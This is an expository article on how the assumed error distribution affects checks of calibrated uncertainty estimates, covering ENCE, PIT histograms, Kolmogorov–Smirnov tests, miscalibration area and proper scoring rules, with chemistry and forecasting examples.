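# Simulated reference values for calibration checks: how the assumed error distribution affects the verdict on a model's uncertainty estimates

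## What does it mean for a stated uncertainty to be calibrated?

Many predictive models attach an uncertainty to each number they produce, such as a margin of error for tomorrow's temperature or for the energy of a molecule. These uncertainties are calibrated when they agree with the errors observed over many predictions. To check this, an auditor computes a statistic from past predictions and their errors and compares it with the value expected for a calibrated model. For several popular statistics, no formula gives that value, so auditors simulate it by drawing artificial errors from an assumed distribution. The verdict can then depend on which distribution they assume.

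In *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, Frömbgen, Surzhikova and colleagues (2026) point out that underestimating uncertainty in computational chemistry leads a laboratory to skip experiments it needs, while overestimating it leads to unnecessary experiments.

### Errors, uncertainties and the distribution that links them

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule's atomization energy, the energy needed to break it into separate atoms, is 400 kilocalories per mole. The prediction's uncertainty can come in three forms. The most complete is a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for the energy, such as a normal distribution with mean 400 and standard deviation 2. An interval with a stated level, such as 396 to 404 at 95%, gives less information. A standard deviation alone, as in 400 ± 2, gives the least and doesn't specify the shape of the distribution.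 This standard deviation is the stated uncertainty, u. Anyone who has the full distribution can calculate the intervals and the standard deviation from it, but recovering the distribution from either of those requires an assumption about its shape.

Suppose an experiment or a more computationally demanding calculation later gives an energy of 403. The error E is then 3, and the z-score, the error divided by the stated uncertainty, is 1.5. Chemists often call the 403 a reference value, but in calibration checks the term means the value that a statistic should take, on average, when the model is calibrated.

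Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, writes the link between errors and uncertainties in one line:

E = u × ε, with ε drawn from D

Here D is a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The zero mean makes the predictions unbiased, and the unit variance makes u the standard deviation of the error. For a calibrated model, the z-scores are draws from D, since E/u = ε. Calibration doesn't require D to have a particular shape. Some methods determine the shape (a Gaussian process, for example, produces normal predictive distributions), but it is usually unknown when developers rescale the uncertainties after training. Pernot also assumes, as a simplification, that D is the same for all the data.

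D can have different shapes for a calibrated model, even though its variance is always 1. For example, it can be normal, or it can be t_s(6), a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom rescaled to variance 1. The Student distribution has heavy tails, which means that it yields very large values much more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. An error beyond four times u occurs about once in 16,000 cases under the normal D and about once in 370 under t_s(6).

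Suppose an auditor assumes that D is normal when it is actually t_s(6), and uses that assumption to build intervals from u. The 95% intervals will contain 94.7% of the outcomes, almost exactly the stated share. But the 50% intervals will contain 56%, and the 99% intervals only 98%, so twice as many outcomes as expected fall outside the 99% intervals. This is why Frömbgen and colleagues warn that a match between nominal and actual coverage (the share of outcomes inside the intervals) at one level does not imply a match at another.

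Some statistics have the same reference value under any D. One is the mean of the squared z-scores, or ZMS, whose reference value is 1 because D has variance 1 by definition. The reference value of the mean *absolute* z-score, however, is 0.80 under a normal D and 0.75 under t_s(6).

It is easy to confuse D with the distribution of the errors themselves. A histogram of raw errors pools molecules that have a small u with molecules that have a large one, so its shape mixes D with the spread of the uncertainties. Statisticians call the result a scale mixture. If g is the distribution of the uncertainties, the errors have the density

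h(E) = ∫ f(E given u) g(u) du

where f(E given u) is D stretched by the factor u. Pernot's example takes a normal D and lets the squared uncertainties, v = u², follow an inverse gamma distribution (a skewed distribution often used for variances) with both parameters equal to ν/2. Multiplying the two densities and integrating over v gives

h(E) ∝ ∫ v^(−1/2) e^(−E²/2v) × v^(−ν/2−1) e^(−ν/2v) dv ∝ (1 + E²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

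which is Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. For ν above 2, the mean squared error and the mean squared uncertainty both equal ν/(ν−2), as they should for a calibrated model. So heavy-tailed errors can come from a perfectly normal D, and an auditor who reads D off the histogram of errors will get it wrong.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions but assigns every molecule the same uncertainty, √(ν/(ν−2)), which is the correct standard deviation of its errors. Its errors are the same Student errors, so its z-scores follow t_s(ν). The two models have the same errors but different D's, because D depends on both the errors and the uncertainties. Heavy-tailed z-scores are therefore not proof of miscalibration, which is why Pernot advises against using normality of the z-scores as a criterion for calibration unless the auditor knows that D is normal.

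### Calibration on average and within groups

The model with the constant uncertainty passes any test of average calibration, which compares the mean squared error with the mean squared uncertainty, or the ZMS with 1, over the whole dataset. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) showed that passing such a test establishes little. Pernot built six synthetic datasets of 5,000 points, starting from one in which the spread of the errors varies from point to point and u follows it exactly, and then spoiled the uncertainties in various ways.

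| Stated uncertainties | Error variance ÷ mean u² | Variance of z-scores | Calibrated at each u? | Calibrated at each input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, normal errors | 0.98 | 1.02 | yes | yes |
| Correct, Student errors (ν = 4) | 1.09 | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| One typical value, varied at random by about 10% | 0.97 | 1.02 | no | no |
| One constant value | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes, trivially | no |
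| Correct values in shuffled order | 0.98 | 53.8 | no | no |
| Correct values doubled | 0.25 | 0.26 | no | no |

Shuffling doesn't change the overall set of errors or uncertainties, so the ratio in the second column stays near 1. The shuffling shows up in the z-scores, because some tiny uncertainties are now paired with large errors. Neither the constant nor the nearly constant uncertainties can be detected from either column.

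Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, found the same weakness in a definition that looks stricter, proposed by Kuleshov and colleagues in 2018. It requires intervals at every confidence level to have the right coverage over the whole dataset. In the 2022 experiment, the true standard deviation of each target lay between 0.1 and 1, and the stated one was a random number between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 separate cases, the coverage was almost perfect at every level, although the stated uncertainties contained no information about the errors.

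They also give an exact case, in which the outcome is a standard normal draw and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a curve with tails so heavy that it has no variance) centered on 0. The forecast's width is the absolute value of a second, independent standard normal draw. The ratio of two such draws follows a Cauchy distribution, so every interval has exactly its stated coverage, even though the width carries no information about the outcome.

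Levi and colleagues ask for calibration conditional on the stated uncertainty u, meaning that among all cases with the same u, the mean squared error should equal u². Because few cases share exactly the same u, they sort the cases by u, divide them into bins of neighboring cases, and compare errors with uncertainties inside each bin. Pernot uses "consistency" for calibration conditional on u and "adaptivity" for calibration conditional on the inputs.

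Suppose the model states u = 2 for a batch that is half hydrocarbons, with a typical error of 1, and half fluorine compounds, with a typical error of about 2.6. The mean squared error of the batch is close to u² = 4, so the bin at u = 2 appears calibrated, even though the stated uncertainty is too large for every hydrocarbon and too small for every fluorine compound. Sorting by chemical composition would reveal this, if the auditor thinks to do it. Smaller bins come closer to testing individual molecules, but each holds fewer errors, so the test in each bin loses power.

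### Stronger and weaker notions for full distributions

When a model gives a full predictive distribution, we can check more than its variance. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) sets out how the notions of calibration relate. The strongest is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases that receive the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. It implies two weaker notions. Probabilistic calibration means that intervals bounded by quantiles of the forecast have the right coverage over all cases. Forecasters check it with the probability integral transform (PIT), the predictive cumulative distribution evaluated at the outcome, which should be uniform between 0 and 1. Marginal calibration means that the average of all the predictive distributions matches the overall distribution of the outcomes.

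A forecast can have either of these weaker properties without the other. The noisy Cauchy forecast is probabilistically calibrated, but it is not marginally calibrated, because an average of Cauchy curves has far heavier tails than the normal outcomes. Resin and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the forecast is a random sample from the distribution of outcomes. A forecaster could predict a molecule's energy this way by drawing ten energies at random from the whole collection and giving each a probability of 10%. The average of many such forecasts reproduces the collection, so they are marginally calibrated. They are not probabilistically calibrated, because the true energy is equally likely to take any of the 11 possible ranks relative to the ten draws. It therefore falls outside their range in 2 cases out of 11, although the forecast gave that no probability.

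A forecast can have both properties without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin (2022) proved this in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, using three equally frequent forecasts for an outcome that falls in a low, middle or high range of equal width.

| Stated chances (low, middle, high) | Actual chances |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
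| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The stated chances are wrong in every row, but for each range the stated and actual chances both average one third. The mistakes also cancel in the PIT.

Auto-calibration is hard to test directly for continuous outcomes, because the definition compares outcomes across cases with the same forecast and there are hardly any such cases. A test set of 10,000 molecules may contain 10,000 different pairs of prediction and uncertainty, with one outcome for each, and one outcome provides almost no information about the shape of a distribution. Resin and colleagues consider the check "very difficult, if not impossible" in this setting. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that formal tests exist but are hard to apply in practice. The check is feasible for yes-or-no outcomes, because the whole forecast is a single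 probability and an auditor can group cases with similar values. Intermediate notions of calibration condition on one feature of the forecast at a time, such as its median or the probability of exceeding some threshold. These are strong, but checking them takes a separate diagram for each quantile or threshold.

Levi and colleagues' condition is also weaker than auto-calibration, since it groups cases by u alone and looks only at squared errors. Auto-calibration implies it as long as the auditor measures the spread around each prediction. Gneiting and Resin give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a center that itself varies with variance 1, and the forecaster knows the center. The forecast is perfect and always has a variance of 1, but the pooled outcomes have a variance of 2. A second forecaster, who does not know the center and always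 issues the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, is also auto-calibrated, so even this strongest notion of calibration does not require a forecast to be informative.

### Why "a calibration error of 0.08" means nothing by itself

Reports often summarize calibration in a single number, commonly the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced. Within each bin, the ENCE divides the absolute difference between the root mean squared error and the root mean squared uncertainty by the root mean squared uncertainty. It then averages these ratios over the bins. A value of 0.08 seems to mean that the uncertainties are off by 8%.

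A model whose uncertainties are exactly right can still have an ENCE above zero. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, computed the ENCE for 5,000 normal errors with perfectly correct uncertainties and got about 0.05 with 36 bins. The score grows with the square root of the number of bins, so 100 bins would give about 0.08 and 15 bins about 0.03. With 50 errors in a bin, the root mean squared error fluctuates by about 10% by chance, and these fluctuations cannot cancel because the formula drops their signs. An ENCE of 0.08 is therefore what a perfectly calibrated model would score with 100 bins, but more than twice what it would score with 15. The factor in front of the square root also depends on the distributions of the errors and the uncertainties, and therefore on the unknown D. For classifiers, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*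 (2026) similarly derives a lower bound above zero for the expected binned error of a perfectly calibrated model.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, compared calibration metrics on 26 datasets, found that the metrics often gave conflicting results, and rated the ENCE among the most dependable. This rating does not conflict with Pernot's result, because they examined how consistently each metric ranks datasets, and a ranking, unlike a verdict on a single model, needs no reference value.

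Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, tested three ways of estimating uncertainty for a network that computes radiation doses for cancer patients. After recalibration, the ENCE values were 0.14, 0.05 and 0.10, which they describe as low. They resampled the patients to give each value a bootstrap interval, which runs from 0.03 to 0.09 for the smallest value. Such an interval shows how much the score might change with a different set of patients, but not what a perfectly calibrated network would have scored on these patients. That score could be close to zero, since each bin pools a great many voxels (the small cubes into which the software divides the body). It could also be well above zero, because errors in neighboring voxels tend to be correlated, so the 45 test patients provide much less independent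 evidence than the number of voxels suggests.

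## What does a PIT check test, and what does it miss?

When a model gives a full predictive distribution, the reference value is known from theory and doesn't need to be simulated. Each outcome's PIT value is the probability that its forecast gave to values at or below that outcome. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and the temperature turns out to be 22. The forecast gave a probability of 84% to temperatures of 22 or below, so the PIT value is 0.84. Over many days, correct forecasts produce PIT values that spread evenly between 0 and 1.

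### Why correct forecasts give uniform PIT values

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, continuous and strictly increasing, and let the outcome Y be a draw from F. For any p between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p

The first step applies the inverse of F to both sides of the inequality, and the second uses the definition of a cumulative distribution function. A variable that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p, is uniform. Because this result does not depend on F, an auditor can pool PIT values from forecasts with different shapes.

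Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the PIT back to Pearson in 1933. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, suggested it as a test of forecasts. Under his "prequential" principle, the assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Dawid's later lecture, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, adds that when each forecast correctly uses the outcomes so far, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. This holds for any data-generating process, so the auditor doesn't need to know the process.

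Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, popularized the PIT check. They showed that no ranking of two wrong forecasts can satisfy every user, because different users lose money from different mistakes. But every user does at least as well with the correct distribution as with any other, so it makes sense to test whether a forecast is correct. They also proved that the PIT values of a correct forecast are independent, because the joint density of a series is the product of each outcome's density given the past, and the transform turns every factor into a uniform density.

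Their simulation shows what testing PIT values for independence adds to testing them for uniformity. They generated 8,000 artificial daily returns with heavy tails and a volatility that varied over time, fitted forecasts to the first half and tested them on the second. Forecasting the same long-run distribution every day gave an almost perfectly flat histogram of PIT values. But the squared deviations of the PIT values from their mean were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because the forecasts ignored whether the period was calm or turbulent. An auditor can only look for such a pattern if the cases have a natural order, which a test set of molecules usually lacks.

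The proof also requires F to be continuous. For a rainfall forecast, F jumps at zero because the forecast gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain. The tutorial *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, from the forecast-checking software library scores, simulates a perfect forecaster of a quantity that cannot fall below zero. When the calculation ignores the jump at zero, about 19% of the PIT values land in the top tenth, and the perfect forecaster appears to predict too little. The usual remedy is to replace the PIT value at a jump with a random number between the values of F just before and just after the jump.

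### Reading the histogram

Different flaws in a forecast give the histogram of PIT values different shapes. The tutorial uses normal forecasts with a mean off by 0.3 standard deviations, or a standard deviation wrong by a factor of 1.3. For those cases, we calculated the share of PIT values in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, shown below. A correct forecast would have 10% in each.

| Flaw in the forecast | Shape of the histogram | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
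|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high | slopes down to the right | 16% | 6% |
| Mean too low | slopes up to the right | 6% | 16% |
| Standard deviation too large | hump in the middle | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation too small | U | 16% | 16% |

When the forecast is too wide, few outcomes fall in its tails and the PIT values cluster around 0.5. When it is too narrow, many outcomes fall in the tails, which puts many PIT values near 0 or 1.

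Some histograms combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues forecast a standard normal distribution for each of their heavy-tailed returns and got a histogram they call a "butterfly", with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. Heavy tails produce this pattern because a heavy-tailed distribution has more very small errors and more very large ones than a normal distribution of the same variance.

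### Testing for uniformity, with and without folding

A histogram from a few hundred cases is never exactly flat, so the auditor needs to know how much unevenness chance can produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of PIT values at or below each level p with p itself and takes the largest gap. Under a correct forecast, the distribution of this gap depends only on the number of cases, N. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the threshold for a test with false-alarm rate α as

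c = √(ln(2/α) / 2N)

At the 5% level this is about 1.36/√N, or 0.136 for 100 cases and 0.071 for 365.

Valentin applies the test to folded PIT values. If U is the PIT value, the folded value is V = |2U − 1|, which measures how far the outcome lies from the forecast median in either direction. PIT values of 0.05 and 0.95 both fold to 0.90. If U is uniform, so is V.

Checking the folded values is the same as checking the coverage of central intervals at every level. The central interval at level λ runs from the forecast's (1 − λ)/2 quantile to its (1 + λ)/2 quantile. The outcome lies inside it exactly when U is between those two numbers, which means V ≤ λ. So the share of folded values at or below λ is the coverage of the intervals at that level. For example, the share at or below 0.9 is the coverage of the 90% intervals. The largest folded gap is therefore the largest difference between actual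 and stated coverage.

An auditor could instead test the coverage separately at, for example, ten levels. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% by ten (the Bonferroni correction) removes the excess false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect. The correction is stricter than necessary here because it allows for the worst possible dependence between the tests, whereas coverage counts at neighboring levels share nearly all their cases. The single test on the folded values accounts for that overlap exactly.

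Folding makes the test more sensitive to a wrong spread and less sensitive to a wrong mean. When the mean is off by 0.3 standard deviations, we calculate a largest gap of 0.12 without folding and 0.02 with it. The unfolded test therefore tends to reject once there are about 130 cases, while the folded test needs about 4,000. Valentin describes a one-sided version, which rejects only when coverage is too low, as "effectively blind to bias". That is nearly right, although a biased mean does lower coverage slightly.

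With either version, a rejection does not identify the fault. For this reason, Diebold and colleagues considered such tests of little practical value on their own and preferred to look at histograms. With a very large test set, the threshold also shrinks toward zero, so even a trivial flaw leads to rejection. To avoid this, Valentin widens the threshold by a tolerance that the engineers choose in advance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05.

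### Four forecasters with flat histograms

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are correct. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation in which each outcome comes from N(μ, 1), the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ is drawn anew at each step from a standard normal distribution. Four forecasters each issue 10,000 forecasts. All four have histograms that look flat and intervals whose coverage is close to the stated level.

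| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + 1, 1) or of N(μ, 1) and N(μ − 1, 1), at random | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), at random | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

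The ideal forecaster passes the PIT check, as proved above. So does the climatological forecaster, who always issues N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of the outcomes. This forecast is the uninformative but auto-calibrated one from the previous section, and auto-calibration implies a uniform PIT.

The unfocused forecaster adds a spurious second hump one unit to the right or left of the correct one. These errors cancel exactly, so the PIT values are uniform. For any p, let x be the point, measured from μ, below which the right-leaning forecast places probability p. Then p = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The left-leaning forecast is the same curve moved one unit to the left, so it places probability p below x − 1. The outcome falls below x with probability Φ(x) and below x − 1 with probability Φ(x − 1). Each forecast occurs half of the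 time, so the share of PIT values at or below p is the average of these two probabilities, which is p.

Hamill's forecaster, based on an example from 2001, gives each task at random to one of three students. One always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third has the right center but too wide a distribution. The share of PIT values at or below p is then

⅓ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ½) + Φ(1.3 Φ⁻¹(p)) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ½)]

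which differs from p by at most 0.0032. At p = 0.05, for example, the shares are 12.6% for the student who forecasts too high and 1.6% for each of the other two, with an average of 5.3%. The two biased students together produce a U, which the third student's hump fills in. With 10,000 forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold at the 5% level is 0.0136, more than four times the departure. By our calculation, the test would need about 180,000 cases before it tended to reject, even though every single forecast is wrong.

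Other checks can separate the four. The ideal and climatological forecasters are also marginally calibrated, but the other two are not, because their forecasts are too spread out on average. The ideal forecaster also has the narrowest intervals and the best proper scores. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts among those that are calibrated.

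Valentin recommends sorting the cases by stated uncertainty and testing each group. This would expose Hamill's forecaster, because the forecasts from the student with the wide distribution would form a separate group with a humped histogram. It would not expose the unfocused forecaster, whose forecasts all have the same standard deviation.

### Who supplied the distribution?

The PIT requires a full distribution. Weather forecasters and economists usually have one because their forecast is a distribution, so a wrong shape is an error in the forecast itself.

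In the simulation by Diebold and colleagues, for example, one forecast tracked the changing volatility correctly but assumed that each day's return was normal, when the true returns had heavier tails. The PIT values showed no remaining correlation from day to day, but their histogram still had a hump in the middle and slight peaks at both ends, because the forecast distributions had the wrong shape even though their standard deviations were right. A bank that relied on this forecast would have underestimated its rare large losses, so it was right for the forecast to fail.

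Gneiting and colleagues found a similar pattern in 5,136 real forecasts from 2003, which predicted wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. One method issued normal distributions, with any probability of negative speeds moved to zero. Its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the outcomes, and its 90% intervals contained 90.4%. Heavy-tailed errors would produce this pattern, but so could other faults. Whatever the cause, the intervals were part of the method's forecasts, so any error in their coverage counts as an error in the method.

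Many machine-learning models in chemistry output only a standard deviation, u, as their uncertainty. Computing a PIT value also requires a distribution shape, and auditors usually assume a normal one. The PIT value is then Φ(E/u), the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at the z-score. These values are uniform only if the z-scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The test therefore checks both that the uncertainties are right and that the error distribution D is normal. A rejection means that at least one of these is false, but the second is the auditor's assumption rather than part of the model's output.

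A model with correct standard deviations can fail a PIT check that assumes normal errors. There is still a case for the assumption. A bare standard deviation arguably implies a normal distribution by convention, and *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes normally distributed errors as the main assumption behind uncertainty estimates. If users are going to treat ±1.96u as a 95% interval anyway, it is also useful to test that use of u by checking whether the intervals have the intended coverage.

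The convention also describes errors in chemistry poorly. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) divides these errors into three kinds: numerical errors, errors from fitted parameters, and errors from approximations in the theory. None of them has to be normally distributed. Errors from approximations often dominate, and an earlier study found that most of their distributions had heavier tails than a normal curve.

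Sometimes the model did produce a distribution, but the researchers discarded it. BEEF (Bayesian error estimation functional) methods calculate each property many times with different parameter values, which yields a collection of predictions. According to Pernot, the published results give only the mean and standard deviation of each collection, and nobody had used the full collections for validation. Anyone checking calibration from the published numbers has to guess the shape of the distribution, even though the method had already computed it.

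### The miscalibration area

Chemists often summarize the check in one number, the miscalibration area. In the procedure Rasmussen and colleagues describe, the auditor counts the share of absolute z-scores above each threshold and compares it with the share expected from a normal distribution, such as 4.5% above 2 and 0.3% above 3. Plotting the observed shares against the expected ones gives a calibration curve, and the miscalibration area lies between this curve and the diagonal. Because the curve uses absolute z-scores, it contains the same information as the folded PIT values under a normal assumption. The area averages the gaps in coverage over all levels, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap.

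Rasmussen and colleagues, crediting Pernot, point out that a non-zero area can mean either that the uncertainties are wrong or that the errors are not normal. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) likewise objects that two distributions with the same variance can have different cumulative distribution functions because one is skewed or has heavier tails. It recommends prioritizing checks that directly compare the size of the errors with the stated uncertainties.

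An area of zero doesn't guarantee that the stated uncertainties are right either. In one example by Rasmussen and colleagues, the errors are 25% too large for cases with low stated uncertainty and 20% too small for those with high stated uncertainty. Each half has an area of 0.07, but the area for all cases together is close to zero.

The same thing happened with real models. Nine random forests (models that average many decision trees) predicted how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and each was tested on 5,000 molecules. For three of the nine, the miscalibration area rounded to 0.00. Yet plots of actual error size against stated uncertainty, with the molecules grouped by stated uncertainty, had slopes between 0.55 and 0.67 instead of 1. For the forest with 1,000 training molecules, the fitted line gives a typical error of about 0.73 at a stated uncertainty of 0.5, and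 about 1.28 at 1.5. The low uncertainties were too low and the high ones too high, and these faults canceled out in the miscalibration area.

### A model with correct uncertainties that fails

The following example is our own calculation. A model states exactly the right standard deviation for every prediction, and its z-scores follow the heavy-tailed t_s(6). The auditor assumes that they are normal. For t_s(6), the share of errors within z stated uncertainties has a closed form:

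C(z) = s × (1 + c²/2 + 3c⁴/8), where s = z/√(z² + 4) and c² = 4/(z² + 4)

At z = 1, s is 0.447 and c² is 0.8, so C is 0.447 × 1.64, or 73.3%. The table compares this model with one whose errors are normal but whose stated uncertainties are 12% too large.

| | Expected under the normal assumption | Correct u, errors from t_s(6) | u 12% too large, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within 1 u | 68.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
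| Errors within 1.96 u | 95.0% | 94.7% | 97.2% |
| Errors within 3 u | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Largest folded gap | 0 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Miscalibration area | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Both have the same miscalibration area, although only one has wrong uncertainties. For normal errors, the area is |½ − (2/π) arctan a|, where a is the actual standard deviation divided by the stated one. This formula reproduces the 0.07 that Rasmussen and colleagues found for errors that were 25% too large or 20% too small. Their nine random forests had areas between 0.00 and 0.05, so a wrong assumption about the tails can shift the area by as much as most of the differences between those models.

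The largest folded gap for the t_s(6) model occurs near the 50% level, where the intervals contain about 6 percentage points too many outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold at the 5% significance level falls to 0.06 at about 500 cases, so the folded test tends to reject the model on test sets larger than this. Without folding, half of the excess appears on each side of the median, and the largest gap is only 0.03. Because the threshold is proportional to 1/√N, the unfolded test needs four times as many cases, or about 2,000, but test sets in chemistry are often larger than that. An auditor who assumed t_s(6) instead would accept the same model with the same data.

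The histogram can also be misleading. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 10 bins, the share of the t_s(6) model's PIT values rises steadily from 8.4% in each outermost bin to 11.7% in each of the two central bins. This hump shape is usually taken to mean that the stated uncertainties are too large. An auditor who followed that interpretation would shrink uncertainties that were exactly right and underestimate the tails even more. The excess of values at the two extremes becomes obvious only with much finer bins. With 100 bins, each outermost bin holds 1.5% of the values instead of 1%.

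A one-sided test for overconfidence has the opposite weakness: it nearly always accepts this model. Coverage falls short only for intervals above about 94%, and never by more than one percentage point, so the test would need about 16,000 cases before it tended to reject the model. With a tolerance of 0.01, at the lower end of Valentin's range, it would accept the model at least 95% of the time, however many cases there were. The shortfall would still matter to an engineer who plans for rare large errors, because twice as many outcomes as expected fall outside the 99% intervals. This excess comes entirely from the assumed normal curve.

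With enough data, the auditor could tell the two models in the table apart, because errors beyond three stated uncertainties are more than ten times as common in the t_s(6) model. But the constant-uncertainty model from the previous section, which cannot distinguish easy molecules from hard ones, can also have z-scores that follow t_s(6). Its PIT values then have the same distribution as those of the t_s(6) model in the table, so a PIT check on the pooled cases could not separate these two models even with an unlimited test set.

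## When does a proper score have a reference value?

A PIT value shows where the outcome fell within its forecast, but not how wide the forecast was. Scoring rules take the width into account. A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast F when the outcome is y, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

Some scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecast's score is the probability density it gave to the outcome, where higher is better. A forecaster who knows that the outcome is standard normal could issue a normal distribution with mean 0 and any standard deviation s. The average score is then 1/√(2π(1 + s²)), which is 0.28 for the honest forecast (s = 1) and rises toward 0.40 as s shrinks to zero, so the forecaster scores better on average by exaggerating their confidence.

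Proper scoring rules remove this incentive. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty of the forecast F when the outcomes come from the distribution G. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition in 1956.

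Two strictly proper scores matter most here. The logarithmic score, or NLL, is

−ln f(y)

where f is the density of the forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where the indicator 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. In the first form, the forecast gives a probability F(x) that the outcome is at most x, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over every threshold x. In the second form, it is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between the draws. If the forecast is a single number, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error, so it has the units of the outcome.

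For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to a large error. Gneiting and colleagues therefore describe the CRPS as more robust. The logarithmic score also depends on the units. Converting energies from kilocalories to kilojoules adds 1.43 to every score, because it divides every density by 4.18.

### Ranking forecasters is not the same as certifying them

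The four forecasters of the previous section, whose PIT histograms all looked flat, received clearly different average scores over their 10,000 forecasts:

| Forecaster | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster last, although the climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated and the two between them are not.

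A decomposition by Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, explains this order. Let G_F be the actual distribution of the outcomes among all cases that received the forecast F. With lower scores counting as better,

expected score = average of S(G_F, G_F) + average of [S(F, G_F) − S(G_F, G_F)]

The first term is the score that the forecasts would get after perfect recalibration, and it is low when the recalibrated forecasts are sharp. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is never negative if the rule is proper. For the climatological forecaster, this penalty is zero, but the first term is large because N(0, 2) is wide.

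A forecaster with good information can therefore be badly calibrated and still score better than one with less information. Suppose a fifth forecaster knows μ but issues N(μ, 0.49), with a standard deviation 30% too small. We calculate an expected logarithmic score of 1.58 and an expected CRPS of 0.58, both much better than the climatological forecaster's, but its 90% intervals contain only 75% of the outcomes.

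With enough data, an auditor can estimate the components of an average score separately. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) divides the average CRPS into miscalibration, the ability to discriminate between cases, and the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. Without such a breakdown, an auditor can't tell whether a score of 0.61 came from a calibrated forecaster facing a hard problem or a miscalibrated one facing an easier problem.

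### The score that a forecast implies for itself

A full predictive distribution F implies a reference value for the score. If the outcomes come from F, the expected score is S(F, F), which depends only on the forecast and is called its entropy. For a normal forecast with standard deviation u, the entropy is 1.419 + ln u under the logarithmic score and u/√π, or 0.564u, under the CRPS. Tsyplakov shows that the expected score of an auto-calibrated forecaster equals the average entropy of the forecasts. That average is the reference value, and it differs between forecasters.

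*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) turns this into an "entropy test". The auditor subtracts each forecast's entropy from its score, then uses a t-test to check whether the differences average zero. A positive average means the forecasts did worse than they implied, a sign of overconfidence. When no formula gives the entropy, the auditor can simulate it by drawing artificial outcomes from the forecast. This requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, because the forecast supplies the distribution.

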